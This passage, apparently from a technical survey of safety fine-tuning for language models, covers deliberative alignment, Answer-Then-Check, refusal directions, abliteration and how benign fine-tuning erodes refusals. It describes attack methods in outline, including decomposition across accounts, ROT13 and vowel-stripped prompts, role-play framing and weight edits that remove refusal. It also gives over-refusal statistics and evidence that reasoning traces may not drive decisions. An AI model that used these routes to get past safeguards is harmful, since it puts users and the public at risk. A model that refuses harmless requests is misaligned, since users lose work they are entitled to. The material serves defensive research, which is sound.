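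A model can offer alternatives often and still give few unsafe responses. Without steering, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct offered one in 90% of its responses, and only 6% of those were unsafe. It probably differs from Llama in how well its original training taught it to write alternatives. Llama seldom wrote them by default, so the steering pushed it to do something it had little training in. A developer adding redirections to an SFT dataset has an advantage because a reviewer can check each target response before training, whereas Kwon and colleagues could only steer the model and see what it wrote.

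A user can also split a harmful project into questions that ordinary people ask, ask them separately and combine the answers. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) points out that a safeguard which sees one request at a time can't distinguish these questions from ordinary use, however good its classifier is. OpenAI's reward has the same limitation because it scores each response by itself. Every partial answer can get a safety score of 1 even if the answers together amount to the guide that the model would have refused to write.

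One reply is that refusal training has the same gap, since a model that refuses harmful requests would also answer questions that look harmless individually. Partial answers add risk only for requests that a refusal-trained model would have declined. How much risk they add depends largely on whether the general information is already easy to find. A list of common car-theft methods adds little to what newspapers print, so ten such answers may add little too. A partial answer is harder to defend in parts of biology, where knowing which general approach works could save someone months.

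A provider could also track what each user has already received. If it could group all the requests that belong to one project, it could stop the project before the user gets the last piece. But attackers can spread their questions over several accounts, and a system that groups too broadly will combine unrelated questions from innocent people and block those questions. When attackers and ordinary users both use new accounts that look alike, stronger protection necessarily blocks more harmless requests. Changing the SFT responses can't remove this trade-off, because no single prompt contains the information needed to spot the attack.

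## Training a model to reason before it refuses

An explained refusal gives its reason after the model has already declined, whereas the reasoning in a trace comes before the decision and can still affect it. Reasoning models already write traces for mathematics and code, and safety SFT can teach them to consider harm in their traces too.

### What the training target contains

Each training record now has three parts: a prompt $x$, a trace $z$ and a response $y$. Markers around the trace allow an application to hide it from the user. The loss covers both of the parts that the model has to write:

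$$\ell(z, y \mid x) = -\log p_\theta(z \mid x) - \log p_\theta(y \mid x, z)$$

The table shows three invented records for the prompt "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house".

| Kind of record | Trace | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | none | I can't help with that. |
| Reasoning about a policy | The user wants instructions for burglary. The policy forbids practical help with property crime, so I should decline. | I can't help with that. |
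| Drafting and checking | I would list ways past a lock and say when to try them. That list would help a burglar, which the policy forbids, so I should decline. | I can't help with that. |

The response is the same in all three, but the training signal differs greatly. Suppose a trace has 60 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.5. Once the trace has concluded that the model should decline, the model gives each of eight refusal tokens a probability of 0.99. The trace then adds 41.6 to the loss and the refusal only 0.08, so most of the loss comes from sentences about the request. With a short direct refusal, nearly all the loss came from one opening token, which the model could predict from a keyword. If every trace starts the same way, though, the model may still be able to predict the trace's opening from a keyword alone.

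### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI introduced this kind of safety training in December 2024 for its o-series reasoning models. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes first training a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data. The model then writes traces and responses with the relevant part of the safety policy in its prompt, and a judge that is also given the policy filters them. Developers run SFT on the remaining examples with the policy removed from the prompts. The same judge serves as the reward model in a final stage of reinforcement learning. The *Beam Model Technical Report* later followed the same routine for generation, filtering and SFT.

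The traces cite the policy and apply it, so SFT teaches the model what the policy contains as well as how to respond. Earlier methods used written principles only to produce or label training examples.

In OpenAI's example, a user wants an untraceable way to take payments for a pornographic website, to avoid the police. The user writes the request in ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, and tells the model not to print the decoded text. In its trace, o1 decodes the message, notes the wish to avoid the police, recalls the policy on helping with wrongdoing and concludes that the user is trying to trick it. It then responds, "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that." A long trace can therefore lead to a direct refusal, but developers using this method can also choose another kind of response, as Yuan and colleagues later did with safe-completion training.

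OpenAI reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at resisting jailbreaks while rarely refusing harmless prompts. OpenAI tested jailbreak resistance with StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests that testers can disguise in various ways, and false refusals with harmless prompts from XSTest. But o1 differed from those models in much more than its safety training, so this comparison is weak evidence about the method.

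Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tried the method on open models. Seven reasoning models served as teachers, writing the traces used to train six smaller or non-reasoning student models. Larger teachers wrote safer responses, but their students weren't reliably safer.

Even after this training, the students were inconsistent. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight responses to each harmful prompt and found that, in many cases where a single sample was unsafe, more than half of the eight were safe. The unsafe responses were also closer to what the student would have written before safety training, both in token probabilities and in internal activations, which suggests that learning to write safety reasoning had not removed the old behaviour. Choosing the response whose activations differed most from those of the original model reduced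 successful attacks by 28% to 35% on three test sets, but it also lowered mathematics scores by 8% and general knowledge scores by 11%.

### Learning in rounds from flawed reasoning

*STAR-S* starts with a model that can already reason and improves its safety reasoning in rounds, without a separate teacher. It uses 5,000 prompts from WildJailbreak and 1,000 general ones.

In each round, the model receives five safety rules and some general rules about being helpful. The developers start some of its traces with a piece of flawed reasoning that the original model wrote without the rules. The model has to notice the flaw and recover. If it still doesn't refuse a harmful prompt, it gets a hint that the prompt is harmful and that the start of the trace may be wrong. The developers then filter the new traces, train on them without the rules or hints in the prompt, and use the resulting model for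 the next round.

The loss leaves out the flawed opening $\hat{z}$ and covers only what follows:

$$\ell = -\log p_\theta(z, y \mid x, \hat{z})$$

This is the same idea as the recovery examples that Qi and colleagues used for responses that start badly, applied to the trace.

The table shows the average share of safe responses across six jailbreak tests, after two rounds.

| Method | DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B | Qwen3-14B |
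|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21.9% | 20.8% |
| Rules in the prompt, no training | 84.4% | 83.8% |
| SFT on data generated with the rules | 81.1% | 87.4% |
| SFT on data from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 92.9% | 91.5% |
| *STAR-S* | 93.6% | 95.8% |

Most of the improvement over the original models comes from the rules. The extra steps helped most with CodeChameleon, which hides requests in custom encryption and code. On that test, SFT with the rules gave 61% and 66% safe responses, and *STAR-S* gave 90% and 95%. Removing either the flawed openings or the hints lowered safety.

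Without the general rules, false refusals rose from 11.6% to 15.9% for the DeepSeek model and from 14.1% to 18.7% for Qwen3, while safety hardly changed. A policy that lists only prohibitions therefore seems to produce overcautious reasoning traces.

*STAR-S* filters its training data with WildGuard, which is a weakness because Feng and colleagues found that classifier the most easily misled by refusal phrases. The developers used a different judge for the safety results, so the scores don't share this flaw, but some of the training traces may have led to responses that apologize and then help.

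### Drafting an answer and checking it

A jailbreak can hide a harmful purpose so well that reasoning about the prompt doesn't reveal it. The harm is usually much easier to see in the answer. Cao and colleagues' method, Answer-Then-Check, therefore trains a model to summarize the answer it would give, check the summary against a safety policy, and only then respond.

Each trace in the researchers' 80,426 examples has a summary of one to five sentences and a safety analysis. Most aligned models won't draft harmful answers, so the researchers got the drafts from Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed refusals from its training data. Other models then condensed the drafts into the summaries and wrote the analyses. About 56% of the prompts are harmless, including 29,072 that imitate the style of jailbreaks.

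The table compares this training with SFT on WildJailbreak's ordinary responses. The safety figure averages results on direct requests and seven kinds of jailbreak, with Llama-Guard-3-8B as the judge. The second figure averages three tests of false refusal, and the third averages tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge.

| Model | Training | Safe responses | Harmless prompts answered | General ability |
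|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | none added | 50.1% | 93.3% | 61.9% |
| | WildJailbreak SFT | 71.7% | 92.3% | 54.5% |
| | Answer-Then-Check SFT | 90.5% | 95.0% | 59.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | none added | 31.3% | 92.9% | 78.0% |
| | WildJailbreak SFT | 64.9% | 91.7% | 72.1% |
| | Answer-Then-Check SFT | 89.5% | 94.5% | 75.5% |

WildJailbreak SFT used 262,000 examples, more than three times as many as Answer-Then-Check. A version of Answer-Then-Check trained only on 63,000 WildJailbreak prompts also did better than WildJailbreak SFT on several attacks, so the extra jailbreak types in the full dataset don't account for the whole difference. Adding reinforcement learning raised the safety figures to 99.3% and 98.4%.

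Cao and colleagues found that models trained on as few as 500 examples were about as safe as those trained on the full set under the four attack conditions they tried. They trained on the small set for 15 passes and on the full set for two. The base models already followed instructions and refused most direct requests, so they may have needed to learn little more than the format.

Cao and colleagues also built their own version of deliberative alignment. On two jailbreaks, it gave safe responses 90.0% of the time, compared with 93.3% for Answer-Then-Check, and the two methods had almost equal rates of false refusal. This small advantage for Answer-Then-Check depends on how well the researchers reproduced OpenAI's method.

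The drawback is that the draft itself may be harmful. A provider can hide the reasoning trace, but anyone running an open model can read it. Reinforcement learning reduced this problem by rewarding safe drafts as well as safe responses. However, a safe draft leaves less harm for the model to detect when it checks the draft, so the training must also be teaching it to recognize harm earlier.

### Three training methods compared

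The best way to test the effect of the reasoning trace is to train the same model on the same prompts with and without it. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) did this in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* for Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, using 16,000 prompts from Alpaca and 4,000 from BeaverTails. The reasoning came from a dataset that Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) presented in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*. They argue that models often reject harmful prompts without representing why the prompts are harmful.

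A third version used ORPO, a preference method that trains on a better response while lowering the odds of a worse one. ORPO needs pairs of responses, so Nguyen and colleagues used a different set of 11,179 prompts. Any difference between ORPO and the two kinds of SFT could therefore come from the data, the method or both.

They measured harmful compliance on 2,000 disguised prompts from WildJailbreak and 420 from StrongREJECT, false refusal on 250 harmless XSTest prompts, and knowledge on 200 MMLU questions. The MMLU figures come from a later experiment with its intervention set to zero. A range means that repeated runs gave different results.

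| Model | Training | WildJailbreak compliance | StrongREJECT compliance | False refusal | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | none added | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% | – |
| | SFT | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% | 35.5% |
| | SFT with reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% | 31.5% |
| | ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% | 28.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | none added | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% | – |
| | SFT | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% | 52.5–53.5% |
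| | SFT with reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% | 41.0–43.0% |
| | ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | none added | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% | – |
| | SFT | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% | 55.5–59.0% |
| | SFT with reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% | 64.5% |
| | ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% | 49.5–57.0% |

Adding reasoning lowered false refusals in all three models, by 17 to 38 percentage points. It also sharply cut compliance on StrongREJECT for Llama and Gemma. The benefit on WildJailbreak was small, and Qwen3 didn't improve. ORPO gave the lowest compliance on both harmful sets, but for Gemma and Qwen3 it caused more false refusals than SFT with reasoning.

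Nguyen and colleagues detected false refusals by matching stock phrases, so Gemma's 0.8% may be too low. They also turned Qwen3's built-in thinking mode on for the reasoning version and off for the others, so the comparison for that model doesn't isolate the effect of the training data.

Reasoning lowered the MMLU score by 4 points for Llama and by around 11 for Gemma, and raised it by at least 5 for Qwen3. With only 200 questions, the margin of error on each score is about 7 points, so Llama's drop could be chance, but Gemma's probably isn't. Part of Gemma's drop may be due to format, since the questions ask for a single letter and Gemma writes a reasoning trace first.

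#### Which disguises worked

StrongREJECT's prompts include direct requests and six kinds of disguise, with 60 prompts for each. Some disguises change the framing, for example by asking for role-play or a Wikipedia article. Others change the spelling by using ROT13 or removing the vowels.

After plain SFT, Llama and Gemma were most vulnerable to prompts that reframed the request. Llama complied with 65% of the role-play prompts, and Gemma with roughly 50% to 60% of the reframed prompts. With reasoning, Llama's compliance rate on such attacks fell to about 10% to 17%, and Gemma's worst rates fell to about 20%. With ORPO, Llama resisted nearly all of these attacks and Gemma resisted all of them.

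Qwen3, by contrast, resisted framing fairly well under all three methods but was vulnerable to altered spelling. Before the added training, it complied with over 70% of prompts in each altered spelling. Even after ORPO, it answered 18.3% of prompts written without vowels.

#### What changed inside the models

Nguyen and colleagues used 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts to study how each model arrived at a refusal. They took the difference between a model's average activations on the two groups as its refusal direction. In all three models, the directions after plain SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction after SFT with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen3, the signal along this direction peaked in the middle layers after plain SFT and ORPO, but built up gradually after SFT with reasoning.

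They then replaced the activations of one component at a time during a harmful prompt with those from a harmless prompt. The effect of each replacement is

$$\Delta = \frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{harmful}}}{L_{\text{harmless}} - L_{\text{harmful}}}$$

where $L$ is how much the model favours a refusal token over a compliance token. A value of 1 means that the component accounts for the whole difference between the two prompts, and a negative value means that it was holding refusal back. The components were attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLPs, which process each token separately.

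- **Llama:** after plain SFT, the largest effect came from an attention head that suppressed refusal (−0.33). After SFT with reasoning, it came from an MLP that promoted refusal (+0.90). ORPO spread the effect over several MLPs.
- **Gemma:** after SFT and ORPO, all the tested components promoted refusal by similar amounts (+0.24 to +0.47). After SFT with reasoning, a few MLPs dominated, and the strongest suppressed refusal (−0.44).
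- **Qwen3:** MLPs dominated under all three methods. The top ones promoted refusal after SFT and ORPO, but the strongest suppressed it after SFT with reasoning (−0.36).

Training with reasoning produces a different internal pattern, though not the same one in every model. Some of the difference could arise because a reasoning model is about to start a reasoning trace when the prompt ends, while the others are about to start a response.

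Nguyen and colleagues suggest that plain SFT is vulnerable to framing because it concentrates refusal in attention heads. This explanation fits Llama but not Gemma, where SFT spread the effect evenly and framing still worked. After ORPO, Gemma had a similarly even pattern but blocked every attack. The internal measurements help show how refusal changes, but they don't yet predict which attacks will succeed.

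### Longer outputs and lost ability

Writing a trace slows the model down, even on harmless requests. On mathematics problems, Cao and colleagues' Qwen model wrote 911 tokens per answer after Answer-Then-Check training, up from 550, and took 33% longer. On harmful prompts it was faster than before, because it wrote a brief refusal instead of a long harmful answer. Adding 1,000 ordinary examples with no trace taught the model to skip the check on normal questions, which cut the mathematics answers to 600 tokens and left safety about the same.

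How much general ability a model loses depends heavily on which model writes the traces. In *STAR-S*, the model writes its own, and average scores on four general tests changed by at most half a point. In Pathmanathan and Huang's experiments, a 14-billion-parameter student lost 48% to 57% of its general performance after learning from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher. SFT copies the teacher's weaker reasoning along with its safety decisions.

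Leaving out the reasoning can be worse for a model that normally reasons. The DirectRefusal method pairs every harmful prompt with the same fixed reasoning trace and an immediate refusal. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) notes that this can restore refusals but substantially weaken the model's reasoning. In the *ThinkSafe* experiments, a small Qwen3 model trained this way refused 83.6% of XSTest's harmless prompts.

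### Whether the trace drives the decision

All of this assumes the model uses its trace to decide. It might instead settle on a refusal early and then write reasoning to match. Evidence from other tasks suggests that traces can be misleading. *Mind the GAP* (2026) cites a finding that models mentioned the hints they had used in fewer than 20% of cases.

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) studied refusals in four open reasoning models with roughly 7 to 20 billion parameters. They trained a simple classifier on each model's activations at the first token of the reasoning trace to predict whether the final response would be a refusal. Balanced accuracy ranged from 76% to 88%, where guessing would give 50%. The text of the first token was almost useless for prediction, so the information was in the activations.

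Even when a response can be predicted early, the reasoning could still determine it, because the activations used for the prediction could shape that reasoning. Ri and colleagues therefore cut traces short and sampled eight responses from each. In most cases, the responses were already consistent in whether they refused after the first 20% of a trace. The models switched between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards help in some traces, but 71% to 92% of these switches had no significant effect on the final response.

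Turning thinking off left the usual decision unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts. When thinking did change decisions, it reduced one kind of error but increased the other, and no model improved on both.

Ri and colleagues applied six safety training methods to each of the four models, and none of the 24 combinations reduced both harmful compliance and false refusal. *ThinkSafe*, for instance, lowered Qwen3-8B's compliance on a difficult set of harmful prompts from 86.9% to 30.9% but raised its false refusals from 6.0% to 44.6%.

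These results conflict less with Nguyen and colleagues' than they seem to. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, reasoning reduced false refusals compared with plain SFT, but all three models still refused more harmless prompts than before any added training. Cao and colleagues improved both rates over the original models, perhaps because more than half of their prompts were harmless.

The test with shortened traces is also limited because any reasoning could easily be over by the 20% mark. In one trace, Nguyen and colleagues' Gemma model gives its decision and main reason in the first sentence, which describes the question as harmful because it seeks a way to deceive a doctor. If the training traces all begin with a verdict, the model has the same incentive to rely on keywords as it does with a fixed refusal. Traces that describe the request before judging it would be a sensible alternative,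 although none of these experiments compares the two orders.

Training on reasoning traces could help even if the model doesn't write any when it responds. Learning to predict an explanation changes the same weights that produce the decision, and may make harm easier to recognize from the prompt alone. To test this, researchers could train one copy of a model with traces and another without, then have both respond without writing any. If the copy trained with traces made fewer errors, the benefit would come from training, and a developer could keep much of it without generating longer outputs.

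## How refusals hold up after later training and changes to the model

Models are often changed after safety training. Companies fine-tune released models on their own data, and anyone with an open model's weights can edit them directly. How well refusals survive these changes depends partly on what safety SFT changed in the model, which depends on how much the base model could already refuse.

### Refusal in base models

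In 2024, researchers sent 100 harmful requests to three base models: Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, and their chat versions refused 90%. The prompts framed each request as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, and a refusal is a plausible way to continue such a dialogue. Recent pretraining data also contains conversations with ChatGPT, which often refuses. But LLaMA 1, whose training data predates ChatGPT, still refused about half of the requests, often bluntly or by claiming not to understand.

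The rate varies a lot between models. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) sent 60 AdvBench prompts to each released stage of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The base model refused few of them, while the versions after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning refused nearly all. The 48% figure is an average for three models, and safety SFT can add many more refusals in some models than in others.

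### The refusal direction

Researchers can compare refusal in base and chat models using the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Adding this direction to the activations tends to make a model refuse even harmless requests, and removing it tends to make the model answer harmful ones.

In the 2024 experiment, adding the direction made the base models refuse more than 88% of the harmful requests. For Qwen and Gemma, a direction taken from the chat model worked in the base model too, and removing it eliminated nearly all of the base model's refusals. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have strengthened a mechanism that these two models already had. In LLaMA 1, however, removing the direction did not stop the base model from refusing, so fine-tuning may have changed more in that case.

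A single direction is also too simple a description of refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. These included refusals of requests that concerned crime or hate speech, were incomplete, were beyond the model's abilities, or addressed the model as if it were human. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between pairs of directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical, and a few pairs were almost unrelated.

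Adding any of the 11 directions nevertheless had a similar effect on how often Gemma refused. The researchers built a test set on which each unmodified model refused half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones. With strong steering, Gemma refused 92% to 100% of the harmful prompts and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones, whichever direction they used. The wording of the refusals differed by direction. The direction from human-like requests produced refusals about not being a person, while the one from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. Directions from harmful requests produced moral judgements or warnings about safety and the law.

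Rates this close to 100% can't show much difference between directions. At lower strengths, the directions from requests unrelated to safety raised refusals a little more slowly, and in Qwen the direction from incomplete requests had almost no effect. Joad and colleagues also broke the activations into smaller features. They found some specific to particular styles and subjects, but also a core that all kinds of refusal shared, so the similarity isn't only a ceiling effect.

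Removing refusal components can also change the style of a refusal. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports a test on Gemma-2-9B-IT in which the share of harmful prompts receiving a formal refusal fell from 100% to 75%. Another 15% of the prompts received a deflection, such as a change of subject, and 10% received neither. A test that checks only for stock phrases would count both groups as lost refusals.

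### Extended refusals

Short, repetitive refusals may make the refusal direction easy to remove, so training on longer, more varied refusals might make it harder to remove. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) tested this in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, using "extended refusals". They used GPT-4o to generate responses to 4,289 harmful prompts. Each response contained a neutral overview of the topic, a refusal statement and a short ethical rationale. The researchers mixed these with 5,711 ordinary examples and fine-tuned three chat models on the 10,000 pairs.

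They then edited the weights of the original and fine-tuned models to suppress each model's refusal direction. The table shows the models' refusal rates on 550 harmful questions, their MMLU scores, and the share of responses that remained coherent.

| Model | Version | Refusals before edit | Refusals after edit | MMLU before edit | MMLU after edit | Coherent after edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
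| Llama-2-7B | original | 100.0% | 20.7% | 47.5 | 46.8 | 100.0% |
| | extended refusals | 100.0% | 92.7% | 46.4 | 41.8 | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | original | 93.1% | 15.1% | 65.6 | 64.0 | 100.0% |
| | extended refusals | 100.0% | 90.9% | 65.0 | 64.5 | 98.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | original | 93.8% | 13.6% | 60.9 | 59.6 | 100.0% |
| | extended refusals | 100.0% | 96.7% | 59.6 | 54.4 | 96.2% |

After the edit, the models trained on extended refusals still refused 91% to 97% of the questions, compared with 14% to 21% for the original models. The training lowered MMLU by about one point, and the edit lowered it by another five points each for Llama and the smaller Qwen model. The second loss affects only those who edit the model, so it could count as an advantage of the defence.

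The refusal rates may be somewhat too high. The judge labelled responses as safe or unsafe, so it may have counted incoherent text as a refusal. But even if all of Llama's incoherent responses were wrongly counted, its refusal rate would still be about 82%. A second classifier gave similar rates, from 89% to 95%.

It is much less clear that the style of the refusals made the difference. Abu Shairah and colleagues compared their models with the original models, not with copies trained on the same prompts with short refusals. The fine-tuned models had therefore seen thousands of extra safety examples as well as a new refusal style, and any safety training on those prompts might have made refusals harder to remove.

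An extended refusal first describes the topic, much as an ordinary answer would, and declines only later. Even if style explains the gain, the cause could be this delay, the varied openings, the rationale or just the length. A better experiment would edit one set of responses into several versions, as Kim and Kim did for false refusals.

Abu Shairah and colleagues' explanation is also incomplete. They measured the distance between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, and argue that their models keep refusing because the edit reduces this distance less, which is true in relative terms. But the original Llama model still had a distance of 83 after the edit, when it refused only 21% of the questions, while the model trained on extended refusals had a distance of 75 before any edit and refused all of them. Evidently, a model can answer harmful prompts even when its average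 activations on them are far from those on harmless ones.

Labunets comes closer to the missing control, by keeping the prompts fixed and varying only how the refusals begin. If $c_k$ of $N$ refusals start with token $k$, a simple measure of variety is

$$\frac{N}{\max_k c_k}$$

The variety of first tokens in a set of refusals can be measured by dividing the number of refusals by the number that start with the most common first token. The result is 1 when every refusal starts with the same token. If 40 refusals are spread as evenly as possible over 16 first tokens, the most common token appears 3 times, so the result is 40/3, or about 13. When the first token is always the same, training pushes the activations for different prompts in nearly the same direction, which makes the resulting refusals easier to remove together.

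To test this, Labunets fine-tuned versions of the small OLMo 2 chat model to refuse 40 chemistry questions, with each version's refusals starting with between 1 and 16 different tokens. Labunets then compared the first checkpoint of each version that refused at least 60% of the time. Suppressing the refusal direction removed fewer refusals from the versions with more varied openings. The wording of refusals can therefore affect how well they last, at least in a small model that had already received safety training. The questions were harmless, and the experiment didn't test overviews or rationales, so it supports only part of the case for extended refusals.

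### Why harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals

Most people who change a model do not want to remove its refusals. For example, a company might fine-tune a chat model on customer questions and helpful answers. This dataset contains no harmful requests or refusals, so the loss does not increase if the model stops refusing. Safety training also mostly affects the first few tokens of a response, so a modest shift towards cooperative openings can undo it.

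A lower refusal rate doesn't show whether the model has lost the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones or can still distinguish them but refuses less. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, tested this on 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. They used three sets of general instructions (Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca) and two sets of narrower tasks (GSM8K mathematics and MedQA medical questions).

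Training on general instructions caused most of the increase in harmful compliance. Alpaca raised it by at least 10 percentage points in all 21 runs that used LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices, on the seven main models. Dolly did so in 18 of 21 runs and Code-Alpaca in 15. The two task datasets mostly had little effect, but GSM8K raised harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points in OLMo-2-13B. The table gives the range of harmful compliance across the LoRA runs, each using only 1,600 examples.

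| Model | Before | Runs with a rise of 10 points or more | Other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 34.0–59.0% | 0.3–1.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 23.3–33.7% | 1.4–3.8% |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 46.2–91.7% | 21.9–28.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3% | 18.1–23.6% | 1.7–15.3% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0% | 11.8–47.6% | 0.3–8.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4% | 13.2–35.8% | 0.7–11.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 13.2–21.9% | 0.3–1.0% |

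To find out what had changed, the researchers trained simple classifiers on each original model's activations to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. They then applied these classifiers, without retraining, to the fine-tuned versions. They did this at the last token of the request and at the last formatting token before the response begins.

At the end of the request, the classifiers were as accurate as before in every version (at least 97.7%). Just before the response, they missed a median of 39% of the harmful requests in the versions with weakened refusals. The activations for these requests had moved towards those for harmless ones, most of all for the requests that the model went on to answer. So the models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but this distinction had become less likely to lead to a refusal.

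*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism near the output that implements refusal. In both cases, the evidence does not show whether the change in activations causes the weaker refusals or only accompanies them. Training on harmful examples may do more damage. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that just ten such examples displaced the refusal-related directions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and proposes preserving those directions during fine-tuning.

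The two points also gave different results on harmless look-alikes. On prompts from sources not used to train the classifiers, the classifier just before the response flagged 97% to 99% of harmful requests but also 47% to 83% of the harmless look-alikes in OR-Bench. The classifier at the end of the request flagged only 1% to 6% of the look-alikes but caught only 27% to 51% of the harmful requests. The activations just before the response therefore seem to track whether the model is inclined to refuse more than whether the request is harmful.

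### When the trained change matters more than the topic

Fine-tuning services often screen training data for harmful content, but this screening can miss data that weakens a model's refusals. In *Safety Offset Learning* (October 2026), Wang, Hu and colleagues trained three chat models to answer harmless requests that the models had tended to refuse. The data contained nothing harmful, and a safety classifier flagged none of it, but the models also became more willing to answer harmful requests.

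A judge model scored the responses from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help). On AdvBench, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 1.13 after training on ordinary harmless data, 2.82 after training on harmless data it had tended to refuse, and 4.64 after training on openly harmful data. The order was the same for all three models on all three test sets. The effect was larger when the model had a stronger original tendency to refuse the training prompts, and much smaller when it could learn a narrow exception instead of a general change.

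A simple model of refusal helps to show how this could happen. Let $h$ be the strength of the harm signal in a prompt, $g$ the weight the model gives that signal, and $b$ its general tendency to answer:

$$P(\text{refuse}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(gh - b)}}$$

Suppose $g = 1$ and $b = 3$. The model then has a 95% chance of refusing a harmful prompt with $h = 6$, a 73% chance of refusing a harmless look-alike with $h = 4$, and a 5% chance of refusing an ordinary prompt with $h = 0$. Training the model to answer a prompt lowers $g$ in proportion to $h \times P(\text{refuse})$, which is zero for the ordinary prompt and about 2.9 for the look-alike. If $g$ falls to 0.5, the chance of refusing the harmful prompt drops to 50%, while the chance for the ordinary prompt stays at 5%.

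The formula agrees with the main findings. It leaves the harm signal $h$ unchanged, as Cao and colleagues found at the end of the request. Refusals of ordinary requests also hardly changed in Wang and colleagues' test, going from 3.0% to 3.5%. But the formula doesn't explain why training on Alpaca weakens refusals more than training on mathematics problems does, unless some Alpaca prompts are closer to requests the model would refuse.

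The two studies also disagree about how harmful it is to train on ordinary instructions. In the table above, compliance in Llama-3.1-8B rose to at least 34% after training on general instructions, while Wang and colleagues found that training on a cleaned version of Alpaca left the same model close to its original behaviour. The cleaning or the training settings could explain the difference, so developers should measure the effect of each fine-tuning run rather than infer it from the type of data.

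The result also matters for false refusals. The standard remedy is to add harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, paired with helpful answers. This also trains the model to switch from refusing to answering. In safety SFT, the harmful prompts in the same dataset counteract that change. A developer who later tries to fix false refusals using only the harmless look-alikes would lose this effect. Even when the training data included harmful prompts, Xue and colleagues' closely matched harmless examples led to somewhat more harmful compliance than ordinary instructions did.

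### Helpful examples in the prompt

Examples can also weaken refusals without any change to the weights, if they appear earlier in the conversation. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, mixed two kinds of example in the prompt: harmless requests with helpful answers, and harmful requests with answers that complied. None of the examples contained a refusal. The researchers then asked a new harmful question, drawn from a pool of 1,404, and fitted this model to the results:

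$$\log \frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log(N_h + 1) + \beta_2 \log(N_b + 1)$$

$P$ is the probability that the model complies, and $N_h$ and $N_b$ are the numbers of harmful and harmless examples. The two kinds of example had different effects in all four main models, which would not happen if the models had learned only that the assistant always complies.

Harmless examples reduced harmful compliance in two models. For Gemma-4-31B, $\beta_2$ was −0.20, so going from no harmless examples to 32 would roughly halve the odds of complying. The effect was similar for Llama-3.1-8B. These examples may reinforce the pattern of an ordinary helpful assistant, which also refuses harmful requests. The effect was negligible for the finished OLMo-3.1-32B model and slightly positive for GPT-OSS-20B.

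The intermediate versions of OLMo are the most informative for safety SFT. In the version trained only with SFT, $\beta_2$ was +0.09, so 32 harmless examples would raise the odds of harmful compliance by about 38%. After DPO, the effect disappeared. Dai and Patel suggest that SFT leaves refusals tied to how cooperative the model is in general, and that preference learning separates the two. But they tested this in only one model family, and the separation doesn't protect refusals from later training. OLMo-2-13B had been through DPO before Cao and colleagues fine-tuned it, and it still lost many of its refusals.

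### Adding safety data to later fine-tuning

One defence is to include safety examples in the later fine-tuning. *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (Ham, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared this with safety training done before customers fine-tune a company's model on their own data. The customer data was 1,000 examples, mostly from GSM8K, with a varying share of harmful ones. The table shows how often the resulting models gave harmful responses on a separate test.

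| Safety training | No harmful customer data | 10% harmful | 30% harmful | 50% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 examples, before fine-tuning | 4.9% | 48.1% | 78.2% | 79.8% |
| 10,000 examples, before fine-tuning | 2.2% | 16.2% | 57.3% | 71.3% |
| 1,000 examples, during fine-tuning of the base model | 0.9% | 2.0% | 4.3% | 15.7% |

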